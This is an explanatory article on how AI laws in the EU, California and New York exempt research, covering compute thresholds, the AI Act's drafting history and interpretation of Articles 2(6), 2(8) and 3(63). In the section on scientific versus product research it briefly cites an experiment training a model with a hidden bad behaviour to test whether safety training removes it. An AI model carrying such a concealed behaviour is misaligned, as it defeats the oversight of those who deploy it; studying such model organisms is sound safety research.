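# Research exemptions in AI laws and where their boundaries fall

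## How AI laws can leave research out

A research exemption is a rule that excludes research from a law. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually have one, though not always under that name. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has exemptions for science and for work on unreleased products. New York's law on the most capable AI models has an exemption for universities. California's law on the same kind of model has no such clause, but it covers only developers who train models above a certain size, and most academics' models are far smaller.

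The line between research and product is harder to see in AI than in many other fields, because the two can be the same file. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that make the model work, so a researcher who publishes them has published the model itself. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms of Major AI Conferences*, trace much of the trouble with the EU's clauses to this overlap between scientific output and what the law regulates. The companies that build the strongest models also do research on them every day, some of it hard to distinguish from university research.

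### What sets a law in motion

An AI law applies when somebody takes a particular step with a model, such as starting to train it, using it in-house, releasing it, or selling it. Different laws start to apply at different steps.

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have required the developer of a very large model, before training began, to secure it against misuse, build the means to shut it down and write a safety protocol. More duties would have applied before the developer used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

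California's later law, the State of California's *SB 53* (2025), imposes different duties at different stages. A person becomes a "frontier developer" when they start training a large enough model. The biggest developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Developers must publish a report only when they deploy a new model, and the definition of "deploy" excludes giving the model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. An outside laboratory can therefore test a model without triggering the duty to publish a report. This exclusion works as a research exemption, although it appears among the definitions and has no heading about research.

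The EU AI Act mostly applies once a system or model is placed on the market (first made available in the EU, paid or free) or a system is put into service (supplied for first use, including the provider's own use). Some duties can still arise during training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers of the largest models to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the top EU threshold, which can happen before training ends.

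How much research an AI law covers, before any exemptions, depends largely on when the law starts to apply. A law that applies from training covers research by default, and needs an exemption or a high threshold to exclude it. A law that applies from release doesn't cover work that stays in the laboratory, no matter who does it or how dangerous it is, but may cover an academic who uploads a model.

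### Four kinds of exemption

Legislators can exempt research from AI laws based on its purpose, its stage, who does it, or its size. Each method has a typical flaw.

The most natural way to exempt research is by its purpose. The EU AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory and non-binding preamble, as reproduced in the online AI Act Explorer). But a purpose can be mislabelled. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the example of Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. Mislabelling does not always succeed, and the same paper mentions American companies that pleaded "experimental use" against patent claims while pursuing revenue, and failed. A court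 needs some test of what research is before it can decide whether a label is false. However, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, the Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither.

An exemption by stage applies regardless of motive. The same recital exempts product-oriented research, testing and development from the Act's provisions until the system or model is put on the market or into service. A company may develop prototypes freely, so long as the finished product complies. But the developer largely decides when this stage ends, and a model used only in-house may stay "in development" for a long time while its owner uses it extensively. The recital does limit the exemption by preserving the Act's separate rules on real-world testing, meaning trials outside a laboratory or simulation.

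New York's exemption depends on who does the research. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. California's law has no such provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An accredited university is easy to identify, but a company could use one as a front by paying for the work, lending staff and computers, and collecting the model afterwards. The words "to the extent" reduce this risk somewhat, because the law still covers a university's commercial work. An earlier version, the State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, followed its university clause with a rule on the later transfer of a model. Joint projects are harder to handle than fronts. In a paper announced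 in Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argued that the EU proposal failed to account for modern research, in which public and private bodies work together.

A law can leave research out without defining it by setting a size threshold. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anyone whose models fall below the compute threshold is exempt, including professors and hobbyists. Size thresholds are easier to check than a developer's purpose, but they go out of date.

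### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the figure is a total for the whole job, not a speed. For a language model of the usual "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

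Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens, which are the words or fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is approximately how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

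Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Developers can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak the chips actually reach. In one example, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that training reaches half of it. At that rate, training the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 66 chips running for a month. The table compares the model's training compute with the three thresholds that matter most in the EU and Californian laws.

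| Training compute (FLOP) | A model that would reach it | H100 chips running for 30 days | Role in the laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^22 | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | about 66 | Below all three levels |
| 10^23 | 7 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | about 78 | EU: a sign that a model is "general-purpose" |
| 10^25 | 100 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | about 7,800 | EU: presumption of "systemic risk" |
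| 10^26 | 500 billion parameters, 33 trillion tokens | about 78,000 | California: SB 1047 and SB 53 |

The example falls just short of the lowest level and would have to grow about 1,200-fold to reach the highest. A well-equipped university can get 66 chips for a month, but very few organisations of any kind can get the 78,000 needed to reach the highest level in that time.

Reaching the 10^23 mark is only an indication that a model can do a wide range of tasks and so counts as a general-purpose AI model under the Act. In the Commission's example, a model that only transcribes speech does not count even at 10^24. A model below 10^23 does count if it can do a wide range of tasks. Research had some influence on where the mark fell. The Commission's consultation draft listed several reference models below 10^23, but the final version dropped them because academic groups and research non-profits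 had trained them only for research, so they did not represent what the Act should cover. At 10^25, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

Compute appeals to legislators because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats it as a proxy for capability, good enough to identify models that deserve a closer look. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators can see who is training at scale because such training consumes scarce chips and energy.

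Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should include in its total the computing used to produce artificial training data or the computing used in failed runs. The Commission has answered both questions for the 10^25 test. Computing that generates non-public training data counts, even for samples the developer discards. Computing for exploratory research does not count if it improved only the researchers' knowledge, not the model. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which would be enough to put the 7-billion-parameter model over the 10^23 threshold.

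A fixed threshold can become too broad or too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, a number that once covered only a few very large companies comes to cover ordinary firms and perhaps university laboratories. Meanwhile, better methods produce more capable models with less training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many of the leading models of the day at mathematics and programming, but its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this type also improve when they get more computing time to work on each question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research. That is also a size threshold, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

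An article from the Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for the general problem of a rule relying on a proxy for what it is meant to address, when that proxy stops working. Legislators anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Laws also differ in how quickly they can be updated. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts the EU, where the Commission can amend the thresholds itself, with SB 53, which requires only a yearly reassessment.

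### Two worries that pull apart

Scientists worry that rules written for products will also apply to researchers who don't make products. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish code and models with their papers so that others can check the results. Wernick and Meding argue that this may count as placing a model or system on the EU market. If it does, and the work falls into a regulated category, the researcher has the same duties as Google or Meta. For a high-risk system, such as one used in medicine or hiring, these include managing risks throughout the system's life, documenting the data and design choices, and planning for failures. Researchers seldom have the money or legal staff for this, and fines under the Act go up to €35 million for the most serious breaches. Wernick and Meding concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first. They expect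 earlier, less visible harm from university lawyers who advise against publishing because the law is unclear.

People who worry about the most capable AI see danger in a broad research exemption. The riskiest work may well happen inside a company before release, and most of it is research in the ordinary sense. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes using in-house models to carry out AI research autonomously as among the most consequential things a developer can do with them. An exemption broad enough to satisfy every academic might cover that too. Companies would have a financial reason to use it. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and add up to 17% to development costs. They also acknowledge that the law is too new for much avoidance to have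 been documented, so they take their examples from whaling and patents.

Wernick and Meding ask for clearer freedom to publish, but warn in the same paper that companies must not use that freedom to avoid their duties. Drafting a law that achieves both aims is difficult because a clause that serves one tends to weaken the other.

### Four cases

Four invented but realistic cases will serve to try out the clauses of each law.

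In Case A, a university research group with nothing to sell trains a language model, writes a paper about it and uploads the weights to a public repository. Anyone, including companies, can download them for free.

In case B, a university hospital has built a system that helps diagnose disease and is now testing it on patients. Whether the system works is a scientific question that the doctors cannot answer from old records alone. But a wrong answer from the system could affect a patient's treatment.

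Case C takes place inside a frontier company, one of the few that build the most capable models. The company uses a new model, which it has not released and may never release, to write code and run experiments for the next one. This is internal deployment, the use of a model only within the company that made it.

In Case D, a start-up with rich investors trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, as large as those of the established companies, but has very little revenue, far below the $500 million at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. A California Assembly committee had proposed a revenue test, then set at $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee may not have meant start-ups that can pay for tens of thousands of chips.

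## 2021–2024: how research exemptions entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 without a research exemption. Article 2, which defined the law's scope, excluded military systems and some foreign authorities that cooperate with European police and courts, but not scientific research. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, contains the original articles.

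The European Commission may have thought that a law about products would leave research alone anyway. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) described the aim as addressing "risks of specific uses of AI". The duties fell on people who placed a system on the market, put it into service or used it. Supplying a system, even for free, counted as making it available only if it was done "in the course of a commercial activity". Work that stayed in the laboratory arguably triggered none of these duties.

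This approach had gaps. Because putting a system into service includes using it oneself, a university could come under the law without selling anything. The definition of a provider covered anyone who developed a system "with a view to" marketing it or putting it into service, so it extended to the development stage. It was also unclear when a free release becomes commercial. Italy wrote beside the definition, "Is remuneration a necessary condition?", although the definition already mentioned supply free of charge.

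The proposal did protect one kind of research. The last sentence of Recital 16 allowed legitimate research on banned systems that manipulate people, as long as the researchers followed recognised ethical standards and did not expose people to harm.

### What governments asked for

The Council of the EU collected comments from 17 governments in a second working paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, dated 18 November 2021. At least eight wanted the law to exclude research or to clarify how it applied to research.

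Czechia and Belgium proposed nearly identical sentences excluding all research activities relating to AI, with no conditions. Belgium believed research was already outside the law and wanted to make that explicit. Both also wanted to delete the sentence in recital 16, which Czechia thought would cause confusion. Sweden would have exempted research only if it had legitimate purposes and followed recognised ethical standards. It argued that ethics rules already existed, that Europe risked losing innovation and competitiveness, and that scientists should be free to study even systems nobody wants to use.

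Portugal and Spain raised the problem of publication, as in Case A. Portugal pointed out that researchers regularly upload models to public repositories, and feared that the law might regulate these researchers or the repositories' operators. It asked for the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service to exclude use "for internal research and development purposes", which would not have covered public uploads. That wording would have helped the company in Case C far more than the university in Case A. Spain's proposal fit the problem better because it excluded open-source systems that their authors publish without intending them for practical operation.

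Slovakia and Malta were more cautious. Slovakia wanted the law to state clearly that it did not regulate research, but added that the text should account for the many AI systems that never stop developing. Malta would have allowed work on high-risk or even banned technology only in a controlled setting, such as a regulatory sandbox, where developers test products under official supervision.

Lobbying is hard to trace from this paper. It lists requests by country, so an idea that began with a university or a software company would appear as a government's own. The Council also deleted parts of the paper before releasing it.

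### The first exemptions

Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's negotiations, circulated a first compromise text on 29 November 2021. The text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), contained two research exemptions, which became the scientific research exemption and the pre-market exemption in the adopted Act.

The first exemption covered AI systems, "including their output", that were "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research" and development. Sweden had wanted the test to be whether the research was legitimate and ethical, but Slovenia's test was whether the system had any other purpose. The exemption probably mentioned output because another clause applied the law to providers and users outside the EU if their systems' output was used in the EU. Without an exception,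 a research team outside Europe might have come under the law by sharing results with European colleagues.

The second exemption covered research and development "in so far as such activity does not lead to or entail" placing a system on the market or putting it into service. This condition made the exemption narrower than it looks, because if a prototype later became a product, the research had led to a release, and a strict reader could conclude that the law had applied to the research all along. A new recital, 12a, added that other AI systems remain subject to the law even when scientists use them in research.

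Slovenia deleted the sentence in recital 16 and changed two definitions. Under the first change, only someone who placed a system on the market or put it into service counted as a provider. Developing a system for that purpose was no longer enough, so much unfinished work fell outside the law. But the second change replaced "own use on the Union market" with "own use in the Union", which made it harder to argue that in-house use falls outside the law because no market is involved.

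The same text exempted general-purpose AI, so releasing or using a general-purpose system would have triggered none of the law's requirements.

The governments unanimously adopted their common position, the "general approach", on 6 December 2022. The position still excluded systems and outputs used only for research and development, according to the European Commission's summary, *Council of EU*.

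### Parliament's text and the arbitrage argument

The European Parliament voted on its own version of the Act on 14 June 2023. In its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament presented the research exemption as a way to boost innovation and support smaller firms. The amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) published in the EU's Official Journal, include a recital that excludes systems "specifically developed for the sole purpose of scientific research". Unlike the Council's text, the recital does not mention putting the system into service.

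Parliament also expected people to misuse the exemption. Article 2 of its draft, as shown in the online comparison of drafts *Regulation Published 2024-07-12* (2024), provided for further rules "to specify this exemption to prevent its existing and potential abuse". It referred to "existing" abuse even though the law was not yet in force. The article also required the AI Office to issue guidance on research.

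Liane Colonna examined the same danger in a paper subtitled "A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?", presented at a seminar that Aalborg University announced for 25 September 2023. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under the lightest available rules. Colonna argued that the problem arose because the proposal overlooked joint public and private projects, which now often span several disciplines.

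Suppose a company pays a university to build a system for ranking job applicants, calls the project scientific research, and takes over the system once it works. The Council's wording should not exempt the system once the company starts using it for hiring, because research is then no longer its sole purpose and the company has put it into service. Parliament's recital would have given the company a better argument, because the exemption there depended only on why the system was developed. Under either text, the company could postpone its duties until the system was finished.

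The exemption for output is harder to defend against Colonna's criticism. The Council's text did not limit who could use the output of an exempt system, or for what purpose. A company might therefore keep the system in the laboratory, where its purpose stays scientific, and use only its output elsewhere.

The words "sole purpose" could also hurt honest researchers, since a whole joint project might lose its exemption if one partner has commercial plans. In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) cite Colonna and similarly argue that the adopted Act relies on an outdated line between commercial and non-commercial research.

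### The final negotiation

On the day of Colonna's seminar, Spain, which by then chaired the Council, sent governments a note on the coming talks with Parliament. The note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), asked whether governments could be flexible on the law's scope regarding national security, open-source software, and references to democracy and the rule of law. It did not ask about research. The two sides' research exemptions were probably close enough for officials to merge without involving ministers.

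Real-world testing needed more bargaining. The Council's general approach had let developers test high-risk systems on people before release, for up to 12 months, if they sent the national authority a plan and it did not object within 30 days. People taking part generally had to give informed consent. To win over Parliament, Spain proposed tighter rules in October, in a further note from the Council of the EU (2023):

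- The authority would have to approve the test, although 45 days of silence would count as approval.
- A test could last six months, with one extension of six more.
- Participants who withdrew could have their personal data deleted.
- Inspectors could arrive unannounced.

These rules covered only listed sensitive uses, such as law enforcement and border control. They did not override existing law on testing regulated products such as medical devices, which matters for the hospital in Case B.

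An undated late draft, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 2*, has both exemptions in nearly their final form, though it numbers two different paragraphs 5a and two 5b. The scientific research exemption now covers "AI systems and models". The pre-market exemption covers research, testing and development "prior to" release, so it now depends on timing, and a later product no longer casts doubt on whether the earlier research was exempt. A new sentence reads: "The testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by this exemption."

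The standard of conduct for researchers changed as well.

| Text | What it protected | How researchers had to behave |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Research on banned manipulative systems | Follow recognised ethical standards and not expose people to harm |
| Council, November 2021 | Systems used solely for research, their output, and research that does not lead to release | Follow recognised ethical standards |
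| Parliament's recital, June 2023 | Systems developed solely for research | Obey the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, EU law and national law |
| Late draft, 2023–24 | Systems and models used solely for research, their output, and research before release | Obey applicable EU law |

Parliament's explicit reference to the Charter was dropped. This may not have weakened the condition, because the Charter is part of EU law. But the Charter mainly binds EU bodies and governments applying EU law, so naming it would have sent private laboratories a clearer signal. Recital 25 of the adopted Act still refers to "ethical and professional standards", according to the text in the AI Act Explorer.

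### A third exemption inside a definition

After 2021 the Council gave up the idea of exempting general-purpose AI, and by late 2023 it wanted rules for general-purpose systems. Parliament wanted rules for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. On 28 November 2023, about a week before the decisive round of talks, Spain proposed a merged version in another note from the Council of the EU (2023). The note introduced the term "general-purpose AI model", and its definition ended: "Research, development, and prototyping activities preceding the release on the market are not covered."

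Spain's note does not explain why the exemption is in the definition. A likely reason is that the Council and Parliament had written their earlier research exemptions for AI systems, while the new duties applied to models. The Act had to specify when those duties began, and the definition was a convenient place to do so. Officials also added models to the exemptions in Article 2, so the Act has three overlapping rules.

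An exemption in the definition works differently from one in Article 2, because none of the duties for general-purpose models apply to a model that falls outside the definition. The sentence in Spain's draft also lacked the conditions that Article 2 acquired, since it didn't require researchers to obey EU law or exclude real-world testing from the exemption. The adopted definition changed the sentence again, to except models used for research activities instead of the activities themselves.

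The same proposal presumed that a model had "high impact capabilities", one of the grounds for classifying it as a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The adopted Act set this threshold at 10^25.

### What the legislators intended

The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 and had a final version in June 2024, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The drafts leave little doubt that the negotiators meant to exempt some commercial research as well as university science. Recital 12a already treated companies' product-oriented research separately in 2021, Sweden had cited competitiveness, and Parliament had cited the needs of smaller firms. A company that develops a prototype without meeting the Act's requirements is using the pre-market exemption as intended. The negotiators deliberately excluded real-world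 testing from that exemption.

It is less clear why Parliament's safeguard against abuse disappeared. The Council may have refused it, or Parliament may have traded it for something else in private talks. Its removal doesn't show that legislators were content to let companies misuse the exemption.

The drafts are a poor guide to Case C, in which a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one. Slovenia wrote the core of the scientific research exemption a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in a text that exempted general-purpose AI completely. Officials later added the word "models" to the exemption. Portugal's request to exclude internal research from the definitions would have helped the company a great deal. Slovenia did not adopt it, but may have thought that its own exemptions already covered internal research.

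## What the adopted EU AI Act exempts

Three binding provisions of the AI Act deal with research, and a project can fall under more than one. Article 2(6), the scientific research exemption, exempts certain systems and models from the Act altogether. Article 2(8), the pre-market exemption, exempts research, testing and development activities before release. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models to exclude those that developers are still using for research or prototyping. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces all three from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments.

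*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, distinguishes Articles 2(6) and 2(8) by the role AI plays in the research. Article 2(6) covers AI that people use to do science and can exempt a system for as long as they use it. Article 2(8) covers research on AI and stops applying when the system goes into use. A biologist who simulates insects with a purpose-built model therefore needs Article 2(6), while a bank developing a loan-scoring system can rely on Article 2(8) until the system starts scoring loans.

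### Article 2(6), phrase by phrase

To be exempt under Article 2(6), a system or model must be "specifically developed" for science and "put into service" for science, and scientific research and development must be its "sole purpose". The exemption extends to its output. The Act defines "putting into service" but not the other terms.

The system or model must have been **"specifically developed"** for science. Pistillo takes "specifically" to mean custom-built for one job. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps any other system that researchers use under the Act. For example, a commercial chatbot is still covered by the Act when a linguist uses it to sort interviews. *Testbed Europe* (2026), published on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, interprets the clause in the same way.

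Many research tools are harder to classify because a laboratory writes the software solely for science but builds it around a commercial model that millions of other customers use. Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the "or" may let one qualify for the exemption without the other. On that reading, the laboratory's tool is exempt and the company that sells the model keeps its duties. That result seems sensible, though no court has confirmed it.

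Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" only for systems, yet Article 2(6) applies the phrase to models too. Officials added models to the exemption late in the negotiations and apparently never adjusted the definition. A court would probably read the phrase loosely for models, since otherwise their exemption would have no effect.

The "and" before "put into service" matters more, because it means a system must be intended only for science both when someone builds it and when someone starts using it. A hiring tool that began as a psychology experiment isn't exempt because it was put into service for hiring, and a commercial model that a university uses only for physics isn't exempt because it was built for commercial use. Hacker and colleagues, whom Pistillo cites, argue that the exemption ends when a system is released publicly, because the public is unlikely to use it for science alone.

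Article 2(6) requires research to be the **"sole purpose"**, so any other purpose, even a minor one, is enough to lose the exemption. The Act's definition of "intended purpose" refers to instructions for use, promotional material, sales statements and technical documentation. Article 2(6) uses a different expression, but an investigator would probably start with the same documents to establish a developer's purpose. A grant application that promises a spin-out company would weaken a claim to the exemption.

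It is less clear what counts as a second purpose. Pistillo quotes a commentary by Van Eecke and Regenhardt, who point out that one project may have both scientific and practical applications. If hoping for a practical result disqualified a project, hardly any medical research would be exempt. The Act's wording allows, but does not require, a reading that would be more workable, which considers what the system itself is for and ignores what others may one day do with the knowledge it produces.

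Article 2(6) is narrow, but the exemption it gives has no time limit and no exception for real-world testing. *Testbed Europe* stresses that only Article 2(8) has such an exception. For example, psychologists who build a system solely to study how people react to advice from a machine could try it on volunteers in a shopping centre without going through the Act's testing procedure. Other EU law, including data protection law, would still bind them, and under recital 25, all researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

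### Recital 109 and the weight of a recital

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which give the legislators' reasons. Lawyers rely heavily on them when an article is vague, as the articles on research are. In case C-215/88 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that a recital may help to interpret a rule. But Pistillo lists a series of judgments, from C-162/97 in 1998 to C-423/23 in 2025, for the principle that a recital cannot override the articles of the same law.

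Recital 109 tests that principle. It concerns the duties of providers of general-purpose models, and it removes the need to comply for people who "develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes", according to the AI Act Explorer's *Recital 109*. The recital encourages these people to comply voluntarily. In several ways it is wider than Article 2(6):

- Developing a model for science is enough, and so is using one. Article 2(6) requires both.
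- The words "specifically" and "sole" are missing.
- Hobbyists benefit as well as scientists.

The words "or use" in recital 109 change little for someone who merely runs a model, because the duties fall on providers. They could matter to a researcher who alters a model so heavily that she becomes the provider of a new one. For example, she might retrain a commercial model to study dead languages. The original company did not build the model for science, so her claim under Article 2(6) depends on whether her retrained version counts as "specifically developed". Recital 109 would cover her more simply, as a person who uses a model for research.

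Pistillo concludes that this wider reading conflicts with EU law, because it would let a recital depart from an article. That must be right where the two clash, but the recital could still help in a case like hers, where the article leaves room for either answer. A regulator might also consider the recital when deciding whom to pursue.

### Science or product?

Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the distinction matters only once a system goes into use. Until then, the pre-market exemption covers both. After that, a system that exists solely for scientific research stays exempt under Article 2(6), while one for product-oriented research comes under the Act.

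Since the Act defines neither term, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which separates the same two kinds of research. REACH exempts scientific research from some of its duties and restrictions if the work is done "under controlled conditions" and uses less than 1 tonne of a substance a year. According to guidance from the European Chemicals Agency, controlled conditions means having procedures to limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as giving only qualified staff access to the substance and collecting the waste. Product research under REACH includes trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

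Pistillo derives two tests from this, scale and purpose, and applies them to AI.

| | Scientific research | Product-oriented research |
|---|---|---|
| Scale in REACH | Under 1 tonne a year, in controlled conditions | Pilot plant or full-scale production |
| Purpose in REACH | Experiment and analysis | Developing a product, a process or a substance |
| Pistillo's examples from AI | Models with a deliberately planted flaw; studies of how a model computes its answers | Training methods that repair weaknesses in current systems; ways to get more work out of the same chips |

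Researchers have built several models that were of little use as products. Some are "model organisms", models with planted flaws, named after the mice and flies that biologists study. In one experiment that Pistillo cites, researchers trained a model with a hidden bad behaviour and then checked whether safety training removed it. OpenAI trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the remaining computations easier to follow. Google DeepMind, working with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, built a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies.

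Pistillo doubts how far the comparison applies. Scale is a poor guide to whether work is scientific. Research at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is about as far from product development as research gets, yet about 3,000 people signed one team's paper announcing the Higgs boson. Advanced AI may be most useful to science in projects of that size. A strict limit on scale would remove the exemption from the work the EU most wants to encourage.

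Purpose is also a poor guide, because research that starts as science may later be used in a product. Pistillo imagines an AI system that invents and tests a new way for models to learn. The result is general knowledge that anyone could publish, but a company might then base its next model on it. It is hard to say whether the original work was scientific, and harder if the company hoped for that outcome from the start. Even the study of how models compute their answers, one of the examples of scientific research, can help a firm that wants to sell a more reliable model.

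REACH is also a weak guide because it defines product research as a kind of "scientific development", so its drafters evidently did not see science and product work as opposites. It does not settle whether scale or purpose prevails when the two tests give different results. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the tonne as a measure of scale. Training compute is the natural candidate, but the EU thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 operations serve other purposes and are unrelated to whether research is scientific.

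The requirement of controlled conditions transfers better from chemicals to AI. Pistillo suggests that the law may be more lenient toward scientific research because an accident in a well-controlled experiment does less damage. That reasoning applies to dangerous models at least as well as to dangerous chemicals, and a regulator can inspect the controls.

A court could instead borrow the much broader interpretation of scientific research in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR's recital 159 includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, and sets no limit on scale. A company laboratory that would struggle to qualify under REACH might easily qualify under this interpretation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed defining scientific research in the GDPR's articles. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific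 Research?*, expects such a definition to become a reference point for other EU laws. Wyber also writes that no EU law currently defines research in its binding provisions, but REACH does.

### Article 2(8): the time before release

The pre-market exemption covers "any research, testing or development activity" until the system is released or first used, whichever comes first. A free public preview ends the exemption, as does giving the system to one pilot customer for everyday work. Calling the product a "beta" doesn't prevent this, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, because the definitions depend on what the developer does with the product. There is a separate dispute over whether a frontier company ends the exemption by using a model on its own research, as in Case C.

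It is less certain which activities the exemption covers during the period. Pistillo divides development into planning and small experiments, the main training run, and the later training that refines a model's behaviour, and thinks the exemption could cover all of these or only some. The word "any" favours covering all of them, but the duties that apply to the largest general-purpose models before release suggest a narrower reading.

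Once a system is on the market, further research on it no longer happens "prior to" release, which raises the question of whether a new version starts a new exempt period. For models, the European Commission does not treat different stages of development as different models, so a company that has released a model would find it hard to present further training of it as new pre-market work. For systems, the Act defines "substantial modification" as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But Article 2(8) does not mention this concept, and it remains unclear whether a heavily modified system gets a new exempt period.

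The exemption saves developers less work than it may seem to, because much of the work has to begin before the legal duty starts at release. A high-risk system must come with documentation of its design and training data when it goes on the market, and a team that kept no records in the laboratory will have great difficulty producing them afterwards. Article 2(8) also requires developers to follow other EU law throughout.

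### Article 3(63): models that do not count yet

The adopted Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so the Act's chapter of duties for general-purpose models does not apply to them.

The exception has no upper size limit, so its wording places an unreleased prototype trained with 10^26 operations outside the definition, just like a student's experiment. This is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission about the largest models. That duty can arise during training, but a model outside the definition should not trigger it.

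Recital 97, parts of which Pistillo quotes, restates the exception in Article 3(63) as covering models that developers use before release for the "sole" purpose of research, development and prototyping. The article does not include the word "sole". Suppose a start-up experiments with an unreleased model and also uses it to draft replies to customers. The article might still except the model because the start-up does use it for research, but the recital would not.

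Courts are more likely to follow recital 97, which narrows an exemption, than recital 109, which would widen one. The article behind recital 97 leaves mixed use open, so the recital can address it without contradicting the article.

In this example the start-up would probably lose the exemption anyway. Under Recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and releases that system or puts it into service. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers that adding a user interface to a model is enough to make it a system, and that a demonstration on a website can count as one. The exempt period for a model can therefore end even if nobody has released the model itself. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do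 not affect people's rights.

| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) | Article 3(63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | Systems and models built and used only for science, and their output | Research, testing and development activities | Models in research, development or prototyping |
| From which duties | All those in the Act | All those in the Act | Those for general-purpose models |
| Until when | No time limit, while science remains the sole purpose | Release or first use | Release of the model, or release or first use of the provider's own system containing it |
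| Real-world testing | Exempt | Not exempt | No rule |

### Testing outside the laboratory

Developers can't learn everything they need from old data and simulations, so they eventually have to test a diagnostic system on patients or a recruitment system on applicants. Article 2(8) excludes these tests from the pre-market exemption, probably because they can hurt people in the same way as a finished product.

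The Act does not forbid testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A test that meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60 does not count as release or first use. If a developer ignores the conditions, an authority could treat the test as the system's first use, and the Act would then apply as if the product were finished.

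Under Article 57, a developer can join a regulatory sandbox for a limited time, following a plan agreed in advance with the supervising authority. The plan may include real-world tests. Participation is voluntary, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that sandboxes are not only for high-risk systems. Authorities cannot fine participants under the Act if they follow the plan and the official guidance in good faith, but participants must still compensate anyone they harm.

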